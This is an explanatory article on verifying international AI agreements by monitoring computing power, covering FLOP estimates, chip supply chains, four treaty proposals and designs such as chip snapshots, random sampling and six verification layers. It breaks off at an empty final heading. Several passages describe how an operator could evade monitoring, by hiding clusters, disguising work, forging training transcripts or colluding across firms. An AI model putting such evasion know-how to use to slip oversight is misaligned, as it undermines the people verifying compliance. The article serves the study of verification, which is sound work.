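# Verifying AI agreements by monitoring computing power and sharing inspections

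## Why computing power can be measured and checked

Compute monitoring is a proposed way to check whether companies and states follow rules on artificial intelligence. "Compute" means computing power, either as a quantity of arithmetic or as the chips that supply it. Building one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. An outsider can in principle count the chips, meter the electricity and inspect the buildings. Most researchers have in mind using compute monitoring to verify an international agreement. A government that worries about AI-assisted weapons, or about AI systems beyond human control, may still refuse to hold back its own industry if it cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same. The research is young, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found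 only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 that dealt explicitly with verifying the most advanced AI.

### Training, inference and the hardware behind them

The AI models at issue are neural networks. A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. During training, a computer works through a vast amount of text or other data, compares the model's predictions with the actual data, and adjusts the weights a little each time. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. A workload is whatever job a chip or group of chips is doing, such as training, inference or weather forecasting.

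Training and inference consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of FLOPs in parallel. Nvidia's H100, the usual example in this literature, performs close to 10^15 (a million billion) per second in the number format most common in training. Companies connect these chips with fast cables to form a cluster, so that thousands of them can work on the same model. A data centre is a building that holds one or more clusters.

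Training works best when the chips are close together. Inference is less demanding, and an operator can spread it over many smaller sites. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. However, a company with a popular product runs many copies, and these fill data centres too.

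### What verification means

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) use "verify" to mean that nations could detect a breach. They want detection to be very likely and to come before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage. A useful method should also rarely raise false alarms.

Any such check involves an operator, the company or state that runs the chips, and a verifier, who checks the operator's claims without taking its word. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes an operator who would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only while it can still appear to comply. If so, the verifier only has to make discovery likely enough to deter cheating, and need not catch every breach. An operator willing to break the rule openly is a problem for enforcement. Baker and colleagues leave enforcement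 out of their study for this reason, and point to a similar division of labour in nuclear affairs, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for breaches and refers apparent ones to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. They add that an operator who shuts inspectors out could count as being in breach for that alone.

### Two ways to size a training run

Two numbers are enough to estimate how much arithmetic a training run takes. For each token, the model makes a prediction, at a cost of roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The computer then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

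*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other calculation starts from the hardware:

*compute supplied = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds*

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% utilisation, supplies 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. It would complete the run above in about 26 days, while a single chip would need about seven thousand years. The company xAI brought its Memphis cluster to 100,000 H100s in July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues,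 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

The same study applies the simple 6 × parameters × tokens rule to Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta documented in unusual detail. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. Where developers have published enough to do both calculations, the results usually agree, and they differ by at most a factor of about two.

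This is close enough to expose a large lie. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat a more than tenfold gap between the two figures as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold would not catch an operator who slightly exceeds a limit and reports a figure slightly below it. The main source of uncertainty is utilisation, which is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, so the run in the example could take between 17 and 52 days on the same machines. Chips also run roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. A verifier who knows only how many chips ran and for how long can therefore narrow the total only to a threefold range, or a wider one if it does not know the number format.

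The two calculations also require different information. One uses the parameter count and the size of the training data, which companies guard closely. The hardware method uses chip-hours, which are less sensitive, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm them. This is one reason Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators. The EU accepts either method for its compute thresholds, the amounts of compute above which legal duties begin, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

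The hardware formula also shows why early warning is difficult. With quarterly inspections, a 26-day run could begin the day after one visit and finish two months before the next. By then the weights, which are only a file, could have been copied anywhere. Five times as many chips would finish the run in about five days. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model of a pause in frontier AI. In the model, as the world's compute grows during the pause, a secret project catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, and the other side has less time to respond. The model's dates depend on its assumptions, but the direction of the effect follows from the arithmetic.

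### Why compute and not data, code or weights

The standard argument for focusing on compute comes from Sastry and colleagues, who argue that compute is detectable, excludable (its owner can withhold it), quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

Large-scale computing is detectable largely because of its size. By their figures, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. On the same basis, the 100,000 chips in the example would draw more than 125 megawatts. A building to house them can cost billions of dollars, and it needs permits, a power connection and a great deal of cooling equipment. Quantifying the compute inside mostly means counting the chips and looking up their specifications. Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and nobody else can use a chip while one customer is using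 it.

Files are harder to control than chips because anyone can copy a public dataset or algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Shavit makes the same point about model weights, which people can copy undetectably and then run on consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues considered tracking electricity instead of chips, but electricity has so many other uses that a verifier would have to inspect far more of the economy.

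Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI, and the finished model, as follows:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

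These ratings are the judgements of researchers who favour governing compute, and nobody has measured the properties they rate. The "high" rating for detectability needs the most qualification, and Sastry and colleagues supply much of it themselves. An operator might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, or spread a training run over many sites. A verifier who finds a data centre still does not know what its chips are doing.

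Shavit stresses this last difficulty. Training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and only the code and data differ. He compares the chips to uranium centrifuges, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long they run and how they are configured. The comparison makes AI verification look slightly easier than it is, because an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, whereas a chip keeps no reliable record of past jobs unless something has logged them.

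### A short list of suppliers

Because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced AI chips, a verifier could count the chips before they are installed in data centers. An advanced AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The leading packaging process, CoWoS, belongs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which also makes most of the world's most advanced logic dies. Printing the finest patterns on those dies requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

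Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. This difference helps verifiers. Most advanced logic goes into other products, so a logic factory's output is a poor measure of AI chip production, while the packaging lines and memory plants that serve this market work almost entirely for AI chips. Verifiers would have only three makers of this memory to watch, which Epoch AI lists as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI also estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

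Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude from this concentration that a verifier could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that in the worst case governments could halt production. They see no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield. However, TrendForce's April market report, *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026), describes packaging orders spilling over to SPIL, Amkor and Intel. This adds plants to inspect, but the number is still manageable because the memory still comes from the same three firms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more worried, and warns that the period in which so few manufacturers control the supply is ending while the monitoring technology that treaties would need is still years away.

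Controls on production also don't cover chips that have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 100,000 chips in the example are about 0.5% of that total.

### Known chips, unknown chips and danger

Whether compute monitoring can support an agreement depends on three largely separate questions.

The verifier needs to check that the known chips are doing what their operators say. In most proposals, operators declare their clusters and workloads to the verifier, who then checks that the declared work produced the declared model. The verifier must also make sure that no large block of chip time is missing from the account. Researchers call this compute accounting. The formulas imply that the 100,000-chip cluster could complete about 14 runs of the example's size in a year. To rule out a single secret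 run, the verifier must therefore account for all but about 7% of the cluster's output, which is difficult because utilisation alone can vary threefold.

Inspecting known sites cannot show whether there are undeclared chips elsewhere. Checking for those requires satellite images, sales records, informants and the tracking of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail before the other parts of a monitoring system do, as breaches come to need less compute and the sites worth hiding become smaller.

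An operator who wants to cheat will choose the method that is less likely to be caught. Suppose a verifier would catch nine in ten attempts to misuse declared chips but only three in ten hidden clusters. The operator would then build a hidden cluster, so the system as a whole would catch cheating only about three times in ten. Baker and colleagues use this weakest-link reasoning to judge proposals, but note that it ignores an operator who combines a small breach at a declared site with a small hidden cluster.

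A verifier could prove that a model took less than a given number of FLOP, but that number might be a poor measure of the model's danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that translating a security concern into a technical rule is a separate, unsolved problem. They also consider only large-scale compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. This excludes a small specialised military model, or a single copy of a powerful model running on a few dozen chips. An agreement could therefore fail to address the danger even if every inspection succeeded.

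The evidence on these questions is of several kinds, which deserve different weight. Most of the literature consists of design studies, which work out on paper how a system could function and how someone might cheat it. A careful design study can find a fatal flaw, but it cannot establish that an unbuilt device will work. The history of arms control shows which inspections rival states have accepted and what inspectors found or missed, though those inspections covered missiles and uranium rather than computing power. Laboratory experiments can measure error rates, but only for the hardware and tricks tested, and a government with more money and a motive may think of better tricks. Satellite images or sales figures can establish that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, while finding nothing is much weaker evidence that no data centre exists. Laws, company policies and diplomatic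 statements show what governments and firms have promised or are formally required to do, but whether they do it has to be checked separately.

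## Proposed agreements and what each would have to check

The four proposals below are ordered from least to most demanding, from an exchange of notices about large training runs to a worldwide halt. They differ in what a verifier would have to observe, how much it could safely miss, and how much access its inspectors would need to the other side's buildings.

### Advance notice of large training runs

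The mildest proposal lets each side build what it likes as long as it tells the other. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and strategy, describes a reference case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run that uses more than an agreed number of FLOP. Either country would breach the agreement if it ran one without declaring it or without letting the other monitor it, whatever the model was for.

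Each government would legally require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which reveal any later alteration. A jointly controlled secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access, an inspection in which the host limits what the inspectors see.

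To tell whether a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what passes over the network and what the training job looks like. It would also have to watch for undeclared clusters and operators who split one large run among several companies or countries.

The article gives no figure for the error that the parties could tolerate, and treats it as a political choice. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and neither number came from seismologists. The purpose of a notice agreement suggests a fairly loose standard, though. If one side misses a run slightly above the threshold, it loses some warning, but its own laboratories are still working at full speed. The standard for timing is much stricter, because a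 warning is of little use once the model is finished, and the 26-day run worked out earlier leaves few chances to give one.

The article states openly that the case also assumes both governments want to avoid surprise more than they want to cause it. A government that expects a short lead in AI to become permanent dominance has no reason to warn its rival.

### A slower pace for automated AI research

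In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assessed the request in August and found "pace" vague enough to cover many different policies.

The institute suggests conditional limits on automated research. Analysts would work out in advance which kinds are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, incentives would shift its chips and staff towards bringing existing AI into wider use or making further automated research safer. AI could still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today. The institute does not think the evidence justifies such limits now, and its recommendations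 are about preparing for them.

This rule would be harder to check than a notice rule. Automated research consists largely of AI models writing code and running experiments, so much of the computing is inference, and the training runs mixed in with it may each be small. Two data centres could run the same model on the same chips, one to answer customers' questions and the other to design the model's successor. Counting FLOP would not tell them apart, so a verifier would have to learn something about the content of the work, which is what companies and governments most want to keep secret.

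The institute lists several technologies that might reveal enough to check an agreement without exposing everything. They include meters on a data centre's power supply, security features inside the chips, re-running a sample of jobs, and a trusted AI inspector that reads secret material, gives a minimal answer and then has its memory wiped. The institute considers none of them mature, and reports that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. A reliable international agreement today would therefore probably require governments to carry out mass inspections or shut data centres down. The institute warns that "pacing" AI development could then mean pausing it.

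Six of its 23 recommendations deal with this gap. The main one is to form a consortium of companies and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would fund prototypes, provide hardware for testing and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Providing hardware would help because a single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. In a proposed competition, teams would run real workloads on small clusters, make mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else had cheated. This could expose weaknesses that designers miss on paper. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says that any measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits,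 even if the risks never materialise.

The institute gives no numerical tolerance either, but says each party would need high confidence that the other has no large unreported data centre. It wants US intelligence agencies to search for these centres, and expects them to play a large role in any agreement that governments reach before the new devices are ready.

### Plan A

Plan A would put the whole AI chip industry under joint American and Chinese supervision. It comes from *AI 2040* (July 2026), a year-by-year scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The group recommends this plan but does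 not predict that governments will follow it.

A blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, sets out the rules for chips:

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers register and accept inspections too, and need further permission to resell.
- Data centres that host the chips register, accept inspections and must have strong defences against cyber-attack.
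- Data centres that train models enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. Someone must also be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either China or the United States halt their work at any time.

These rules require far more access than a notice agreement does. Each country would send auditors into the other's chip factories and licensed data centres, and each would be able to shut down the other's AI industry. The AI Futures Project calls this balance "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. The system would not cover ordinary phones and laptops, because training one frontier model would, by the plan's estimate, take 5–10% of all those in the world, linked together. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double,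 governments might have to cap it or require chips that cannot train AI. After 2030, the plan would also ban the training of new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Plan A's supporters could accept losing track of 1.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down the other 98.5%. It calculates that even if a cheating state put the missing 1.5% to the most dangerous use it could, the state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan is to use that decade to solve the safety problems while letting permitted AI advance under a shared ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate.

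Koopmanschap and Barten, again using Epoch AI's data, attribute about 1.12 million of the world's frontier AI chips to China, so 1.5% would be about 17,000 chips. If each matched an H100, the 9 × 10^25 FLOP run worked out earlier would take them roughly five months. A secret project of this size could train a large model, but China's declared data centres would have more than 60 times as many chips. The number of chips will be much larger by 2029, but the ratio would stay the same if the search were equally effective.

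Both the 98.5% and the decade come from modelling a search that no government has tried. The blogger who reports them also wrote some of Plan A's text. He says the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready, and discloses that he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. The margin also depends on how many chips the search finds. If it found only 90% of them, the hidden share would be almost seven times as large. Publishing all AI research would also help a secret project, which could copy every new method instead of having to discover it.

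### A halt enforced through the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to stop progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which it thinks could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025. The treaty would let people keep using today's AI but prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

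These limits are low. Scher and colleagues note that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. They defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that better algorithms keep getting more capability out of the same compute.

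Periodic inspections would be useless for runs that take seven hours, so MIRI's draft puts the chips under constant monitoring. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would find existing chips, and operators would move them to monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that only MIRI's would gather existing chips in this way, although Plan A now does too. They report that the draft's controls start at clusters of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24, so a cluster below the cut-off would be too slow to complete a forbidden run within any period that matters.

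Article VII of a version of the treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, lists possible checks inside a monitored site, including stationing resident inspectors, installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs at the inspectorate's own facility. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if these checks cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off and inspectors must continuously confirm that it stays off.

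The power-off rule gives MIRI's draft an advantage over less strict proposals, because an inspector can confirm that a building has no electricity without any of the devices that the Institute for Progress wants to develop. But the rule also stops permitted work, and it would do so often for as long as the subtler checks remain unreliable.

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms and anything that would make the treaty harder to verify. Counting chips would do little to detect such research, because a few people can develop a new training method with modest hardware. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar sources, so compliance with these restrictions would be harder to measure than compliance with the rest of the agreement.

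The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council that could later admit other powers. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but both countries would keep the right to verify compliance themselves. Other countries would have to join or face pressure. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They accept that their plan would mean giving up benefits of AI and the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the plan would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that further progress in AI could weaken it.

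### Which agreements states could verify

All four proposals depend on checking what happens inside data centres. In July 2025, a group based mainly at Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compared rules of this kind with other agreements that states might make about AI. They sorted the possibilities into five families and judged how far states could verify an example of each:

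| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to a computational emergency | No | Maybe |
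| Regulate | Rules on data-centre computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Agreements to transfer or pool resources have close historical counterparts, and Harack and colleagues think states could verify them about as well as the earlier ones. A country that sends chips abroad worries that the recipient will use them against it, as does a country that exports civilian nuclear technology. States also know how to run joint institutions, even in industries central to national power, as they did with the European Coal and Steel Community. Agreements on emergency preparations and regulation pose a new problem because one state would have to show another that its computers are following a rule, which satellites and spies can rarely confirm.

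Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification difficult. They assumed that operators will be able to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, so the rules would have to cover small data centres. They also assumed that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. They still concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre AI "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides have checked and trust to process secret data. They expect verification to stay limited for weapons and other mobile devices with AI on board.

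The Oxford report's forecast is therefore cautious about technology and politics but optimistic about effort. The five years begin when governments start to invest heavily. A year after the report, the Institute for Progress estimated that there were barely 50 specialists, which suggests that heavy investment has not started. Nobody has built such a system at scale, so the forecast also relies on the judgement of people who design them. It is not fully independent of MIRI's draft, because Aaron Scher is an author of both, although the Oxford report says that its authors do not all endorse every claim.

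### How much each agreement can afford to miss

How large a hidden cluster must be to matter depends first on the threshold. The table assumes H100s at 40% utilisation and compares MIRI's limit with an illustrative notice threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the size of the run calculated earlier.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
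| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Under the notice agreement, an operator with a site just below that size would need most of a year to complete one undeclared training run, which gives informants and intelligence agencies time to find it. Under MIRI's limit, the same site could produce a forbidden model every three days. The 17,000 chips that might remain hidden in China under Plan A could produce one in less than two days.

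Missing a secret project also does more harm under stricter agreements. Under a notice agreement, the honest side keeps developing its own models. Plan A limits that development, but the limit rises and the declared data centres keep their huge advantage in chips. Under a halt, the honest side stands still, so even a slow secret project will eventually overtake it. If a halt might last decades, verifiers therefore have to find nearly every cluster capable of a forbidden run, and keep finding them as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

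A halt at 10^26 FLOP would be easier to verify, and a notice agreement at 10^24 would be much harder. The parties could therefore choose a threshold they can check, but they would have to accept whatever an operator can build below it. Controlling chip production would help the stricter agreements most. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, whereas it must keep searching if new chips continue to leak out.

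## Design studies of a complete verification system

So far, complete verification systems exist mostly on paper. In the main designs, operators declare what their chips are doing, a verifier checks a sample of the declarations, and someone keeps track of where the chips are. The designs differ on which devices and people should do the checking and how much governments could do before better devices exist.

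### Snapshots, transcripts and a directory of chips

The common structure goes back to Shavit, who in March 2023 proposed a way for a verifier to enforce rules on large training runs without watching every machine. His scheme starts with the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later. Without these snapshots, the chip would have no record of past jobs.

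A snapshot is only a list of numbers, usually covering only part of a model, because operators split large models across many chips. The operator therefore keeps a training transcript for each run, recording the data, code, settings and intermediate copies of the weights. When an inspector retrieves a snapshot, the operator must produce the transcript of the run it came from. The verifier can then re-execute parts of the run to check whether the recorded steps produce those weights. If they do, the verifier can use the transcript to add up the run's FLOP or look for forbidden training data.

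An operator could avoid all of this by training on chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit therefore proposes monitoring the supply of chips and keeping a directory of their owners. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips to confirm that they are at the locations listed in the directory.

The scheme leaves some hard technical problems open. The firmware has to keep working correctly even though the operator owns the machines and can take them apart. An operator might also invent a transcript that ends in the right weights but does not describe how it trained the model. Shavit treats detecting such forgeries as a separate research problem.

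### How many chips to check

One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so the verifier can check a sample of chips instead of all of them. Suppose an operator misuses a fraction *f* of its chips. A randomly chosen chip is innocent with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all land on innocent chips with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one misused chip is therefore:

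*probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

If the operator misuses 1% of its chips, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one misused chip. If the operator misuses a fraction *f* of its chips, a 95% chance takes about 3/*f* checks, or about 3,000 when one chip in a thousand is misused. The size of the cluster hardly matters, since 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

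In the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster, 1% is 1,000 chips, which would take 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At ten random checks a day, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding the run within ten days and about a 95% chance by the time it ended. The operator would gain little by using 100 chips for ten times as long, because each check would be a tenth as likely to hit a misused chip but there would be ten times as many checks before the run finished. These odds hold even if a check reveals only the current job. With snapshots, an inspector can also discover a run that has already ended, although by then it may be too late to prevent harm.

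The formula assumes that the checks are random and independent, and that checking a misused chip always detects the misuse. Each assumption can fail. If someone tells the operator which chips the inspectors will visit, the operator can move the job elsewhere. Inspectors might also save time by checking 30 neighbouring chips in each of ten racks. If the forbidden job fills whole racks, checking more than one chip per rack adds no information. The 300 checks are then only as effective as ten independent ones, and the chance of detection falls to about 10%.

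The chance of detection depends just as much on whether each check recognises forbidden work. If a check recognises it only half the time, 300 checks give a 78% chance of detection. If the operator can disguise the work completely, the chance is zero however many chips the inspectors visit. False alarms also accumulate with more checks. At a rate of 1% per check, 300 checks on an honest operator would raise about three, so the verifier needs some way to investigate an alarm before making an accusation.

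Shavit also considers operators who collude. If ten companies each lend a few chips to a secret run, the misused fraction at any one company may be too small for a modest sample to find. The verifier therefore has to treat all the companies' chips as a single pool. The Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use include 20.2 million frontier chips. If 1,000 of them (0.005%) were misused, a verifier choosing at random from all of them would need to check about 60,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

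### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues extended this approach in July 2025 to cover running models as well as training them. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and adapted a framework used by the IAEA. In their version, a verifier has to establish four claims:

- The operator really did the work it declared.
- The declared work complies with the rules.
- Declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
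- No large undeclared clusters exist.

If all four are true, nobody can have used large-scale compute to break the rules. The first two are separate because an operator can break a rule while telling the truth about it. For example, it might declare that it is running a model for customers and hope the verifier overlooks a missing approval.

The framework applies to many rules besides a limit on FLOP. An agreement might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or prohibit certain biological data in training. In either case the verifier must identify the model, data and code, then run the appropriate test. The operator would declare this material through a system that gives the verifier the test result without giving it a copy of the material.

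An operator could combine small breaches at declared and hidden sites, so Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the amount the agreement is meant to catch.

### Accounting for the remaining chip time

Checking the third claim requires compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computing the chips could have done, subtracts the work the operator declared and the verifier confirmed, and sees whether enough is left for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues describe several signs of a hidden job: the declared work takes longer than it should, the chips use more power than the work requires, or the detailed pattern of their power use and other emissions does not match the work.

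The example cluster supplies about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Suppose the verifier can account for 98% of the cluster's chip time. The other 2% could supply about 7 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so a secret run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 145 days and one of 10^26 FLOP would take about four years. That precision would be enough for a notice agreement with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but not for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a secret run could reach in about two weeks.

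These times assume that the secret job runs at the same 40% utilisation as everything else. An operator might tune it to reach 60%, which would cut the 10^25 run to about 96 days. Even at 40%, a state with ten such clusters could finish the run in about two weeks by combining the 2% from each, if the training method works across separate sites. A tolerance may therefore be too loose for a country with many clusters even if it looks strict for one.

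There is no agreed standard for how much unexplained time is acceptable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that verification should make violations harder by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. An operator limited to 2% of its cluster is slowed only 50-fold, so slowing it more than 100-fold would require the verifier to account for more than 99% of the chip time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, proposes a looser target, in which chips must prove that more than 95% of their computation went to known work. With the remaining 5%, the example cluster could complete the 10^25 run in about 58 days.

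The post is mainly about the narrower problem of secret reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many trial answers and learns from the better ones. The 5% limit is meant to restrict how many of these answers a developer can generate in secret. The author thinks this would probably make such training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that a way around the limit would take at least a year to develop unless AI greatly speeds up the research. The acceptable margin therefore depends on the training method as well as the size of the run, and a better method could make a previously safe margin unsafe.

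### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. A complete layer contains a way to check each of the four claims, so in principle it could verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and model that a chip used | Existing features are probably hackable, and replacing chips is expensive |
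| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Complete coverage needs redesigned hardware, and encrypted data needs a key |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions | Inferring the work from these signals leaves a margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a breach | Only a few loyal people may know |
| Interviews with staff | Admissions and inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
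| National intelligence | Evidence from informants, intercepted messages and computer networks | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

The security features in the first layer include secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then make the chip sign a record of every job. This would give the verifier the most direct view of the computation, but the record would come from the operator's own hardware. Taps and sensors reduce this reliance on the operator's hardware because they are separate devices that the two sides could design together and inspect. Sensors alone cannot show whether a declared training run was genuine, so the layer that uses them also includes re-execution.

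The layers involving people need less preparation. Whistleblower programmes could let employees see part of what their employer has declared, meet the verifier in person at regular intervals and earn rewards for reporting a breach. Large AI projects have many possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues count the names in published reports and find 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A secret project could be much smaller and choose its staff for loyalty, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

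Using several layers of verification helps only if they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss 30% of breaches and their failures are independent, a breach escapes both 9% of the time. If the same trick defeats both, the figure stays at 30%. Whistleblowers and technical checks combine well because tampering with chips or sensors takes engineers, any of whom might talk.

The six layers are not fully independent. The taps and the sensors would both send data to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured, so a compromised cluster could disable both layers. The three layers involving people could also fail together if only a handful of disciplined insiders know about the breach. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", a judgement based on the designs rather than on measurements.

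### What would have to be built

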